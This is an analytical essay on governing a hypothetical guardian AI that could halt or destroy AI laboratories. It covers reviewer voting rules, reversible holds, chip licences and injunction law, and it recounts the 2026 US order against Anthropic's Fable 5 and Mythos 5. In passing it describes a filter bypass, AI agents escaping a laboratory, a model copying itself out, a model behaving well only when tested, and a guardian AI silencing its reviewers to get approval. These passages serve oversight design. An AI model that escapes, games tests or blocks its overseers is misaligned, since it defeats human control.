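A similar law for a guardian AI would let a court ask whether the target was really an AI laboratory and whether the alarm had really sounded. However much time it had, the court could not ask whether cutting the network connection would have been enough, although reviewing that question would probably save the most laboratories.

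The act provides some protection because the boards vote before the deadline starts, which gives officials outside the Treasury a chance to refuse. But those officials are also part of the government, and the company gets its first chance to argue its case in the final 24 hours. Nobody had used the procedure by 2025. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators seized it under an older banking law and its parent company went through ordinary bankruptcy.

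In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents went from their first commands on production machines to administrator rights in under 13 hours. If someone had filed a request when that phase began, the chemical weapons council would have finished just about in time. The bankruptcy-style court would have been half a day late, and the nuclear council would still have been waiting for the target's explanation.

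### How many votes to require

An error rate of one in ten is high for a single reviewer deciding something as serious as destroying a laboratory. A panel can do better, but how much better depends on how many votes approval requires. Suppose three members each approve 10 percent of unjustified acts and refuse 10 percent of justified ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If one vote is enough, the panel avoids a wrongful approval only when all three members get the case right, which happens with probability 0.9³, or 72.9 percent. It therefore approves 27.1 percent of unjustified acts. It refuses a justified act only if all three are wrong, with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If approval must be unanimous, the two figures change places. With two votes, the panel errs if exactly two members are wrong or all three are:

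3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

The last two columns below use the losses from the earlier examples (10,000 for a catastrophe and 100 for wrongful destruction) and leave out the time the panel takes.

| Votes required | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Expected loss if 1 alarm in 10 is real | Expected loss if 1 alarm in 51 is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 0.1% | 25 | 27 |
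| Two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 31 | 8 |
| Three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 271 | 53 |

When one alarm in ten is real, destroying every target without review has an expected loss of 90. Requiring a unanimous vote to destroy a target triples that loss, because the panel would let more than a quarter of the real dangers through, even though it would spare nearly every innocent laboratory.

The best threshold in the table depends on how the expected loss from ignoring an alarm compares with the expected loss from acting on it. With these error rates, one vote is best if the loss from ignoring the alarm is more than nine times the loss from acting, and three votes are best if the loss from acting is more than nine times the loss from ignoring it. In between, a majority is best. A guardian's panel would therefore need to know how often the guardian's alarms are right to choose a sensible threshold.

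The independence assumption is doing most of the work here, and it is the weakest part of the calculation. Three reviewers who read the same summary from the same guardian will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that in half the cases they all rely on one report and give the same answer, right or wrong, while in the other half they judge independently. Each member still errs 10 percent of the time. But a unanimous panel now wrongly approves

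0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05 percent

of unjustified acts, about fifty times as many as before. A majority panel's errors rise from 2.8 to 6.4 percent. If the members always relied on the same report, every threshold would give 10 percent and two of the reviewers could stay in bed.

Better evidence would help more than extra reviewers. One reviewer could work from the guardian's sensors, another from the electricity company's record of the building's power use, and the third could question the laboratory's staff if there was no need for secrecy. Each should record a first vote before they discuss the case. They should then talk, because one of them may have learned about a routine backup that the other two don't know about.

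Requiring more votes also takes more time. Suppose all three members favour an act and each takes an hour on average to reply, with replies arriving at random. The first approval comes after 20 minutes on average, the second after 50 minutes and the third after an hour and 50 minutes. If one alarm in ten is real, and a real danger has a 1 percent chance per hour of getting beyond control, waiting for one, two or three approvals adds roughly 3, 8 or 18 to the expected loss.

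Some members will not reply at all. If a three-member panel needs unanimity and each member is independently reachable 90 percent of the time, it will miss its deadline in 27.1 percent of cases even when nobody objects. A body with a demanding threshold will often fall back on its default, so the default deserves at least as much thought as the threshold.

### Who may act under MIRI's draft agreement

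In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how states might share such decisions about AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. States, rather than a guardian AI, would enforce the halt, but they would face the same choices about votes and what happens when someone does not answer.

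An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could take new action only if both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

| Act | Who must agree | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | A US and a Chinese inspector, both in writing | The run does not start |
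| Pause a run that looks dangerous | The technical body, subject to veto | The pause continues |
| Tighten the training limits in an emergency | The technical body's director | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both Council members | No inspection |
| Destroy AI hardware by military force | Any one member state | The state may go ahead |

The rule on emergency limits is good because the director can act immediately, but the emergency power expires if the Council does nothing. Two inspectors must also approve each monitored training run, so a run cannot start if either does not answer. Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence work similarly.

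The approval requirements in the last two rows are the wrong way round, because one government can decide on an air strike, which nobody can undo, while an inspection, which the Council could call off, needs the agreement of both great powers. The government must have credible evidence, and the strike must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, the government must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But it would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions, and if it ran a guardian AI, the guardian would need nobody else's permission.

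Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They prefer to state the conditions openly, partly as a deterrent, and they set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before using force. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They acknowledge that five days may be too long, and the July attack supports this concern, since it lasted only about four and a half days.

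The Council would review each strike afterwards, but because it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

### When the target has a vote

The same consensus rule would let either country veto an inspection of its own laboratories, or a pause that the technical body had ordered on one of its training runs. Even after the Council approved an inspection, the inspected state would still have to agree to the members of the inspection team. The two countries that do most of the world's advanced AI development would therefore be the hardest to inspect against their will.

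The obvious argument for these vetoes is that neither country would join without them. Scher and colleagues say that the voting rules follow from the balance of power. Their proposal also gives both countries everything the technical body learns, so that each can check on the other with its own intelligence services. A veto would therefore block joint action, but the other country would still know what the technical body had found.

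However, a government that suspects its rival can still strike if a veto blocks an inspection. Losing the milder option is dangerous when the suspicion may be mistaken. A two-hour visit might have shown that the suspect building was a weather-forecasting centre.

Both inspection treaties deal with this by denying a vote to the target and the accuser. That wouldn't work on a council of two, because excluding the target would let its rival decide alone, and excluding both would leave nobody to vote. A council would need neutral members first. With five members, for example, the target could lose its vote and approval could require three of the other four. The rival would then have to persuade at least two states with less at stake. Some of these might depend on the target for chips or protection, so the rule would weaken the veto but not remove all of the target's influence.

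Great powers might accept such a rule. The United States and China both belong to the chemical weapons treaty, under which either could face an inspection it had no power to veto. But they accepted this only for inspections, and no one has tested whether they would let the inspectors in.

In the UN Security Council, a permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but may vote on stronger measures such as sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

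Possible targets can also block a review body from being set up. The nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not, so its voting rules have never bound anybody. If a guardian's mandate needed the consent of every state with a large AI industry, any one of them could stop the guardian from starting work.

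### A default for each kind of act

A guardian AI's default should depend on how much harm a mistaken answer would do and whether anyone could correct it later. With a panel of three and a second panel in reserve, the rules might look like this.

| Act | Votes | If the panel does not answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs or inspect a site | Two to stop it | The inspection goes ahead |
| Pause a run or lock chips for up to 72 hours | None to begin, two to end it early | The hold runs its 72 hours |
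| Extend the hold | Two to approve | The hold continues for 24 hours while the reserve panel decides, then ends |
| Destroy hardware or a stored model while a hold is working | Three to approve | No destruction |
| Destroy a target that nobody can hold | Two to approve | The reserve panel decides at once, and if it is also silent the guardian may not act |

If the judge had not replied by morning, the chips would stay locked for one more day while somebody else reviewed the case. They would then unlock, because otherwise the guardian could close a laboratory permanently by sending its requests to people who never answer.

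Unanimity makes sense for destruction during a hold because a wrongful refusal is much less serious when the danger is contained and the guardian can come back with better evidence. When nothing is holding the target, requiring a third vote would make wrongful refusals almost ten times as common, so a majority is safer.

The last row is the hardest to defend. If the guardian could learn nothing about the case from the reviewers' silence, it would face the same choice as a guardian with no reviewers. In the earlier example, where one alarm in ten is real, the expected loss was 90 from acting and 1,000 from doing nothing, so on those numbers silence should count as approval.

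Reviewers may fail to answer because someone has deliberately stopped them. If silence counted as approval, a guardian AI trying to destroy a laboratory could succeed by keeping the panel from answering, without having to persuade it. An intruder who had learned to imitate the alarm could also get a competitor's building bombed by faking one signal and jamming the panel's three telephones.

A reserve panel makes this dilemma much smaller. If each member is reachable 90 percent of the time, a three-member panel that needs two members fails to assemble in 2.8 percent of cases. With only that panel, counting silence as refusal adds about 28 to the expected loss, while counting it as approval adds 2.5. With a reserve panel, both panels fail in only 0.08 percent of cases, and the added losses drop to about 0.8 and 0.1, so the safer default adds very little. If the catastrophe were a thousand times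 worse, it would take four panels to bring the added loss from counting silence as refusal below one again, which is still a small burden compared with a wrongful strike.

These figures hold only if the panels fail for unrelated reasons. If all six reviewers use the same telephone network, a single power cut could make them unreachable, and an AI that had broken into the network could cut them off deliberately. The panels should sit in different countries and use separate means of communication. Their supervisors should also call them without warning, at night and on holidays, and record how often at least two members of each panel answer.

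## Reversible holds in place of destruction

A slow or divided panel matters much less if the guardian AI has already put its target on hold. In the earlier example, a model could copy itself out of its laboratory at 6 p.m. If the guardian starts cutting the outside connections at 1 p.m., the model has no way out, and the reviewers can meet the next morning.

### From slowing a system to cutting its power

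The table lists the main technical holds, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Hold | What stops | What continues | What the target loses | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | Work that needs speed or scale | The same work at a lower speed | Time, and customers who need quick answers | Remove the limit |
| Cut network access | Copying out, attacks on outside machines | Computing inside the building | Service to customers, access for remote staff | Reconnect, after checking what is waiting to go out |
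| Pause a training run | Further learning | Copies already saved or in use | Work since the last save, rent on idle chips | Restart from the saved state |
| Suspend chip licences | All large jobs on those chips | Stored data, other chips | Every customer's work on those chips | Issue new licences |
| Cut the power | Everything in the building, once backup power runs out | Copies elsewhere | Unsaved work, other customers' service, perhaps some equipment | Restore power and restart the machines in order |

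If a model needs five hours of computation at full speed to become dangerous, running it at a tenth of that speed extends the time to fifty hours. Slowing does little against an agent that has already stolen a password, because logging in takes almost no computation. Cutting the agent's network access works better in that case. Perez describes a narrower measure, which is to remove an agent's permissions or tools but leave it running.

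A hold's severity is a poor guide to how well it contains a danger. Pausing a training run doesn't contain a copy saved the day before, whereas cutting network access contains both the model in training and the copy if the cut covers every route out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a server meant to supply them with software, so a guardian would have to close such servers too.

A pause costs little at first, but the cost grows the longer it lasts. If the developer saves the run every hour, an unexpected stop wastes half an hour of work on average. On 2,048 chips at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when estimating V3's training cost, that is about $2,000. Leaving the same chips idle for 72 hours costs about $295,000. The saved state must also include the records that the training program uses to calculate its next adjustments. With the model's parameters alone, the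 developer could run the model but not properly resume training.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that someone other than the technology's developer or owner may control a switch. For example, a network company may control the connections and a landlord the power supply. A guardian needs agreements with all of them before an emergency. Otherwise, the building itself may be the only thing it can act on quickly.

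### Renewable chip licences

Engineers could also design chips that stop unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator uses a secret key to sign licences, short messages that each allow a chip a certain amount of computing. The chip can verify the signature but cannot forge it. When the chip starts up or has used its allowance, it searches its memory for a valid, unused licence. If it finds one, it keeps running and tracks its usage, for example by counting the ticks of its internal clock. If it finds none, it halts. In a variant described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the chip may instead continue at reduced capacity.

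The regulator can put a data centre on hold by no longer issuing licences, and end the hold by sending new ones, without anyone entering the building. But the chips keep running until their current licences expire. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that if the connection to the regulator breaks, engineers have time to repair it or deliver licences by satellite before the chips stop. A three-day licence takes a day and a half to run out on average, which is too slow if the chips must stop within five hours. Petrie's earlier design would let chips store several licences, which could delay the stop further.

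Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but many network failures would then shut them down too. A guardian would therefore need a separate command that stops them immediately, with licence expiry as a backup in case the target blocks the command.

Licensing also means that the target's chips stop if the regulator does nothing. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, mainly to protect against theft. The same arrangement could limit a guardian. If any three of five key holders can issue a licence, a guardian holding one key cannot shut down a laboratory by withholding it. Petrie also warns that if somebody destroyed every key, the chips would stay disabled permanently, so the holders need backups in different places.

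Aarne, Fist and Withers, writing for the think tank CNAS (2024), proposed starting with software updates that tie exported chips to the terms of their export licences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a more ambitious design in which a separate processor on each chip is used to make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Reviewers might use these claims to confirm that chips stayed idle throughout a hold.

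In 2026 these were still proposals. The best-supported American bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify where their chips are. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and in July it was likely to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to a report carried by Senator Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). But CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has stated that its products contain no kill switches and that kill switches are a bad idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Building the feature into hardware might take eighteen months to four years, and it could take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

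### What to keep for the reviewers

A hold gives reviewers time, but they also need evidence to examine. The guardian or its operators should preserve the model's weights, the state of the training run and the laboratory's logs. They should also keep records of the guardian's own decision, including its raw sensor readings, its software version, the rule it applied and any milder measures it rejected. If the alarm was based on a test, reviewers must be able to repeat that test on the same model.

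The reviewers also need to know that nobody has altered the files. On the first day, the operators can give them a hash of each file, a short string that would be different if even one parameter changed. Routine deletion is another risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions a 30-day retention period for data from customers of its model Fable 5. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, evidence can be lost before a six-week hold ends, so the hold should also suspend deletion.

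The obvious objection to preserving a model's weights is that they remain dangerous. A thief could copy them within minutes, and a later government might use a model that an earlier one had sealed. Destroying every copy would end both risks.

Split custody reduces the risk of theft. The operators encrypt the weights and divide the key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = x² + 2x + 7, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22) and so on. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. With only two points, the crossing could be at any height, so two dishonest custodians learn nothing about the key. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers.

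If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of having their part stolen, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance that a thief obtains three parts is about 0.12 percent. The same figure applies to losing the key by accident. With a single custodian, each risk would be 5 percent.

Custody leaves some danger, because reviewers must unseal the model to test it. They should do that on machines with no outside connection and reseal it afterwards. If they conclude that even a sealed copy is too dangerous, they can still order its destruction and keep the logs and test results.

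### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's June 2026 action against Anthropic shows how a hold can work with hardly any of these arrangements. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of US export controls against a specific leading AI model.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

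On Thursday evening Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, showed officials a way around the safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported instead that the administration had asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours.

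Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the formal order at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. The 90-minute deadline therefore came from an informal demand. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic took more than four hours to carry it out, and had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, he cited export rules about foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether these rules apply. The military intelligence rule concerns users in a defined group of countries that includes Russia and China,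 while the order covered foreigners everywhere. It is also unclear whether anyone has exported the model, because a person who asks it questions never receives it.

Officials and their allies gave their reasons elsewhere. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

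Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a comment describing the method by Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who read Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers turned its fixes into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

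A harmless bypass can still show that a filter is unreliable, and officials with a few hours to decide might reasonably worry about what else would get through. Mowshowitz thought the government's case was baseless, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down while it argued.

Over the next two weeks the company examined the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the one attack Fable had demonstrated. These are the target's own results, but others can repeat the tests because the models still exist. Anthropic's new filter blocked the method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than the old one. Anthropic says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed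 that they were extremely strong.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that over 100 companies and agencies were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was back the next day.

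So engineers reviewed the technical claim, but no independent body decided whether the order was justified. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. In a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

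A court may dismiss a challenge to a hold if the hold ends before the court rules. In 2007 the State Department stopped refusing a company's applications for export licences while the company's appeal was pending. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the appeal as moot, because nothing was left to decide, and cancelled the lower court's judgment. An enforcer can therefore avoid an unfavourable ruling by ending a hold early enough, then impose a similar one later. A guardian's reviewers should have the power to finish a case after the hold has ended.

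Reversibility was still valuable because Anthropic could not have compared Fable with other models or repaired its filter if the government had ordered the company to delete the weights. But the order also covered Mythos, although the complaint was only about Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out researchers whom the company needed to fix the problem. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that the order hurt defenders against cyberattacks, whom Mythos was meant to help.

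### The Boeing 737 MAX and the end of a hold

Lutnick's letter imposed the restrictions "until further notice" and set no technical test for lifting them. Customers had so little information that Mowshowitz turned to prediction markets, which put the chance of Fable's return by July 1 at about 55 percent.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled a longer hold better. On March 13, 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months and killed 346 people, it grounded the type by emergency order, one of the stopping powers that Perez cites. The FAA could not yet say what Boeing had to repair, because investigators were still working on the second crash. It kept the order in force until it issued another, but it let airlines and Boeing apply to fly the aircraft without passengers for storage, maintenance and testing. Boeing's engineers could therefore work on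 the problem during the hold, whereas Anthropic's foreign staff could not work on theirs for two weeks.

Investigators found that flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it intended to require and invited comments. It ended the grounding that November, after 20 months, on the condition that airlines install software that compared two sensors, separate some of the wiring, retrain pilots, and test each aircraft before it carried passengers again.

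A guardian may also have to impose a hold before anyone knows what would make the target safe. Somebody should then have a deadline, perhaps a week, for publishing conditions the target can meet. Requiring Fable to resist every possible bypass would have kept it offline indefinitely, since Anthropic believes no developer can achieve this today. For the model that copied itself in 3 of 100 trials, a workable condition might be that an outside tester runs 3,000 consecutive trials without a copy.

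Not all regulators elsewhere followed the FAA. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX only in January 2023. A laboratory with data centres in several countries could likewise remain partly closed after a guardian released it, unless those countries had agreed in advance whose decision they would follow.

### Holds that become permanent

Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 but only 380 in 2019, when its rival Airbus delivered 863. Boeing was large enough to survive, but a start-up with one product might not be.

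AI companies have less time to recover. If a laboratory is three months ahead of its rivals, a 72-hour hold uses up about 3 percent of its lead, and thirty consecutive holds use up all of it. A company can lose its customers and its best staff this way even if the guardian returns every chip and file intact. Competitors also keep releasing models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a group of government-approved partners on the day that Mythos partly returned, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

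If the rival's model has the same dangerous ability, placing a hold on one laboratory mainly changes who is ahead. A guardian should therefore check whether the evidence applies equally to other laboratories and, if it does, hold all of them or none. In June, officials did claim to have made such a distinction, and one told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. But that claim was about the model's full abilities, while Anthropic's tests concerned what the bypass had actually released.

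Customers can suffer permanent harm too. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. Restoring the model on the nineteenth day would not help a firm that had closed on the tenth. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, a security executive expects small companies to suffer most, because they tend to depend on a single model.

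A substitute can prevent much of this damage. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June. When its new filter blocks a request to Fable, the company sends the request to one of those models. A guardian could require important services to name and test a substitute in advance, then switch them to it when a hold begins.

### Expiry, fresh evidence and milder measures

Under the voting rules suggested earlier, a hold expires after 72 hours unless reviewers extend it. The guardian should also need new evidence for each extension. If it could renew a hold every three days with the same sensor reading, the expiry date would not limit how long the hold lasts.

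Suppose the guardian begins with a 10 percent suspicion, and outside testers then run a test that would expose a real danger 80 percent of the time and never condemns a harmless model. If the model passes, the suspicion falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2 percent.

A second, independent pass reduces it to about 0.4 percent. The case for the hold is then about twenty times weaker than when the hold began, even though the original alarm is still on file.

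This reasoning would be weaker if the model behaved well only when it suspected a test. If the test revealed a real danger only 20 percent of the time, one pass would lower the suspicion from 10 to about 8 percent. Reviewers would then have grounds to extend the hold or release the model in stages. In June, Mythos went back to selected organisations before Fable went back to the public. Staged release gives the guardian more chances to notice a mistake, but some customers wait longer than others.

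A guardian should also have to use the mildest measure that will contain the danger. In June the government could perhaps have let Anthropic keep Mythos running for its existing partners while the company repaired Fable's filter. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was so broad because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant withdrawing the model, Lutnick answered that this was the point. A duty to choose the mildest measure would require an enforcer to have several tools and to explain why it rejected the gentler ones.

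Starting too gently can be dangerous, because a model that detects its connection slowing may rush to finish copying itself. "Mildest sufficient" should therefore mean the mildest measure that is likely to work at the first attempt. With a cooperative developer, that may be a phone call. If an AI agent is already trying to escape, the guardian may have to cut every connection and stop the chips at the same moment, then restore whatever turns out to be harmless.

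### When no hold will do

A hold cannot contain a model whose copies have already spread to machines nobody has found. Locking the original laboratory might still be useful, because its staff and logs could help find the copies, but it would not give the reviewers more time. A guardian also cannot recall something a model has already released, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

A hold can also be impossible. A hostile state might run its model in a military bunker with its own power supply and no outside connections. The guardian would have no network connection to cut, and soldiers would prevent anyone from locking the chips. The guardian's only options might be negotiation and force.

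Stopping a system may itself cause irreversible harm. If a hospital network or an electricity grid depends on the suspect AI, even a brief pause could kill some patients. Operators need a manual backup or a simpler program ready to take over. Without one, a hold deserves almost as much advance scrutiny as an attack.

Even when a guardian must destroy something, it can often choose what. Wrecking the transformers that supply a data centre leaves the owner with an expensive repair, while bombing the machine hall may kill the night staff. If the backup generators are few and easy to disable, disabling them and wrecking the transformers may be enough to shut the data centre down.

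## Interim injunctions and stays

Even when a hold is well designed, somebody must still decide whether it should continue and whether the guardian AI may do anything more severe. Courts often have to make such decisions before they know who is right. An interim injunction is a court order that requires or forbids conduct until the court decides the case. A stay suspends an enforcement decision while somebody challenges it.

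A guardian AI might ask a judge for an interim injunction to halt a laboratory's training run until the court has examined the evidence. A laboratory that had learned of the guardian's plans might ask for one to stop the guardian from destroying its machines. Judges would apply the same legal tests to both requests, but the laboratory would also have to reach a judge before the guardian acted.

### The American and English tests

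American federal courts take their test for interim injunctions from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they feared it would injure whales and dolphins. Chief Justice Roberts required an applicant to show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which Roberts thought too lenient.

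A guardian with a 10 percent suspicion would probably fail this test, because it would be unlikely to win its case and the catastrophe would be unlikely to happen. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, favoured a sliding scale, on which an applicant with a very strong case could get an order with less proof of harm. Brown and Fazio, writing for *Ecology Law Quarterly*, argue that the majority never ruled on that approach. A guardian would need the reverse, a rule that let the size of the harm make up for a weak case.

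The guardian might do better as the defendant. The Navy's claim that the restrictions would spoil its training was also a prediction. The appeals court had dismissed it as speculative, but Roberts deferred to the senior officers who made it. If judges trusted a guardian's forecasts as much as an admiral's, laboratories would seldom win. But the Navy had trained with sonar for forty years, and no guardian has comparable experience with AI catastrophes. Roberts also pointed out that sonar training was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. A training run larger than any before it might be such an activity, which would help the guardian.

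English judges require less of the applicant at the start. In the patent case *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd*, Lord Diplock (1975) held that an applicant needs to show only that there is a serious question to be tried, not a better than even chance of winning. The judge then considers whether money could compensate the applicant for having to wait until trial. If it could, and the defendant could pay, the judge normally refuses the injunction. If it could not, the judge considers whether money could compensate the defendant for a mistaken injunction, since the applicant has to promise to pay for any loss it causes.

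If there is doubt about whether money would adequately compensate either side, the judge weighs the "balance of convenience", comparing the harm each would suffer. Diplock advised judges to keep things as they are when the other factors are about even. Hill (2025) writes in *Commercial Injunction* that the Court of Appeal restated these principles that year.

A 10 percent suspicion backed by repeatable tests could well raise a serious question, so a guardian would probably find an English judge easier to persuade. Diplock also reasoned that interrupting an established business does more damage than preventing someone from starting something new, which only postpones it. On that view, a judge should be more willing to delay a new training run than to withdraw a model that hospitals already use. A laboratory could use the same argument against a guardian that wanted to demolish it.

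### The Leubsdorf–Posner rule

In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that a judge who must decide early should try to minimise the irreparable harm that a mistake would cause. Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, expressed this as a formula. His case was also about closing surgical wounds, this time with staples. The judge should grant the injunction only if

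P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the applicant will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses the order and the applicant turns out to be right. Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order and the defendant turns out to be right. Harm to other people counts on whichever side it falls. Posner offered the formula as a summary of what judges already did and accepted that they usually cannot put numbers on its terms.

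Suppose a guardian has announced that it will destroy a laboratory's machines, and the laboratory asks a judge to forbid this until trial. As in the earlier examples, there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, wrongful destruction counts as a loss of 100, and a catastrophe as 10,000. The laboratory will win at trial if it is harmless, so P is 0.9. Hp is the loss from wrongful destruction, 100, so the left side of the formula, P × Hp, is 90.

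Hd depends on what restrains the laboratory before the trial. If nothing does, and a real danger would certainly escape in that time, Hd is 10,000. The right side is then 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000, and the judge refuses the injunction. If the guardian has imposed a hold that works 95 percent of the time, Hd is 500 and the right side is 50, so the judge forbids the destruction. With these numbers, the laboratory wins if the hold works more than 91 percent of the time.

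An innocent laboratory therefore has a good reason to cooperate with a hold. Letting inspectors seal its chips would help it more than producing evidence that raised P from 90 to 95 percent. If nothing restrained the laboratory, that evidence would not be enough, because the left side would be 95 and the right side 500.

Now suppose the guardian is the applicant, asking the judge to pause a training run. P is 0.1 and Hp is 10,000, so the left side is 1,000. If the pause would do 20 units of harm to a harmless laboratory, the right side is 0.9 × 20, or 18. The formula strongly favours a pause, although the guardian will probably lose at trial. The same request would probably fail under the American four-part test.

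Money can reduce the harm of a mistaken pause. The applicant in Posner's case had posted a $5 million bond, from which the defendant could recover its losses if the injunction proved wrong. A guardian has no money, so its sponsors would have to provide the bond. But the defendant filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, and Posner recognised that an award might come too late to save it. A small laboratory might likewise need some of the money during the pause.

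### When both sides claim irreparable harm

A laboratory facing demolition and a guardian facing a catastrophe can both truthfully say that their harm would be irreparable. The judge then has to compare the amounts. Rearranging the formula shows how sure of victory the laboratory must be:

P > Hd / (Hp + Hd).

If the two harms are equal, the laboratory needs a better than even chance of winning. If the guardian's possible loss is five times the laboratory's, as in the example with a hold, the laboratory needs a chance above 83 percent. If the guardian's possible loss is a hundred times as large, the laboratory needs a chance above 99 percent. Very few laboratories could show that at an early hearing, even if they were harmless.

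A judge can sometimes avoid this choice with a narrower order. In the sonar case, the trial judge first banned the sonar outright for the remaining exercises. After the appeals court asked for a narrower order, the judge replaced the ban with six restrictions, and the Navy challenged only two of them. A judge dealing with a guardian could treat cutting the connections, locking the chips, deleting the model and demolishing the building as four separate requests. The judge might readily grant the first two and refuse the others, and then neither side would suffer its worst loss unless the hold failed.

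### A small chance of catastrophe

The formula works badly when the claimed harm is enormous but very unlikely, for the same reason that the earlier model of waiting did. A judge who relied on it would let a guardian bomb a laboratory with 100 people inside if the chance of human extinction were one in a million but not if it were one in a billion, and no court could tell which figure was right.

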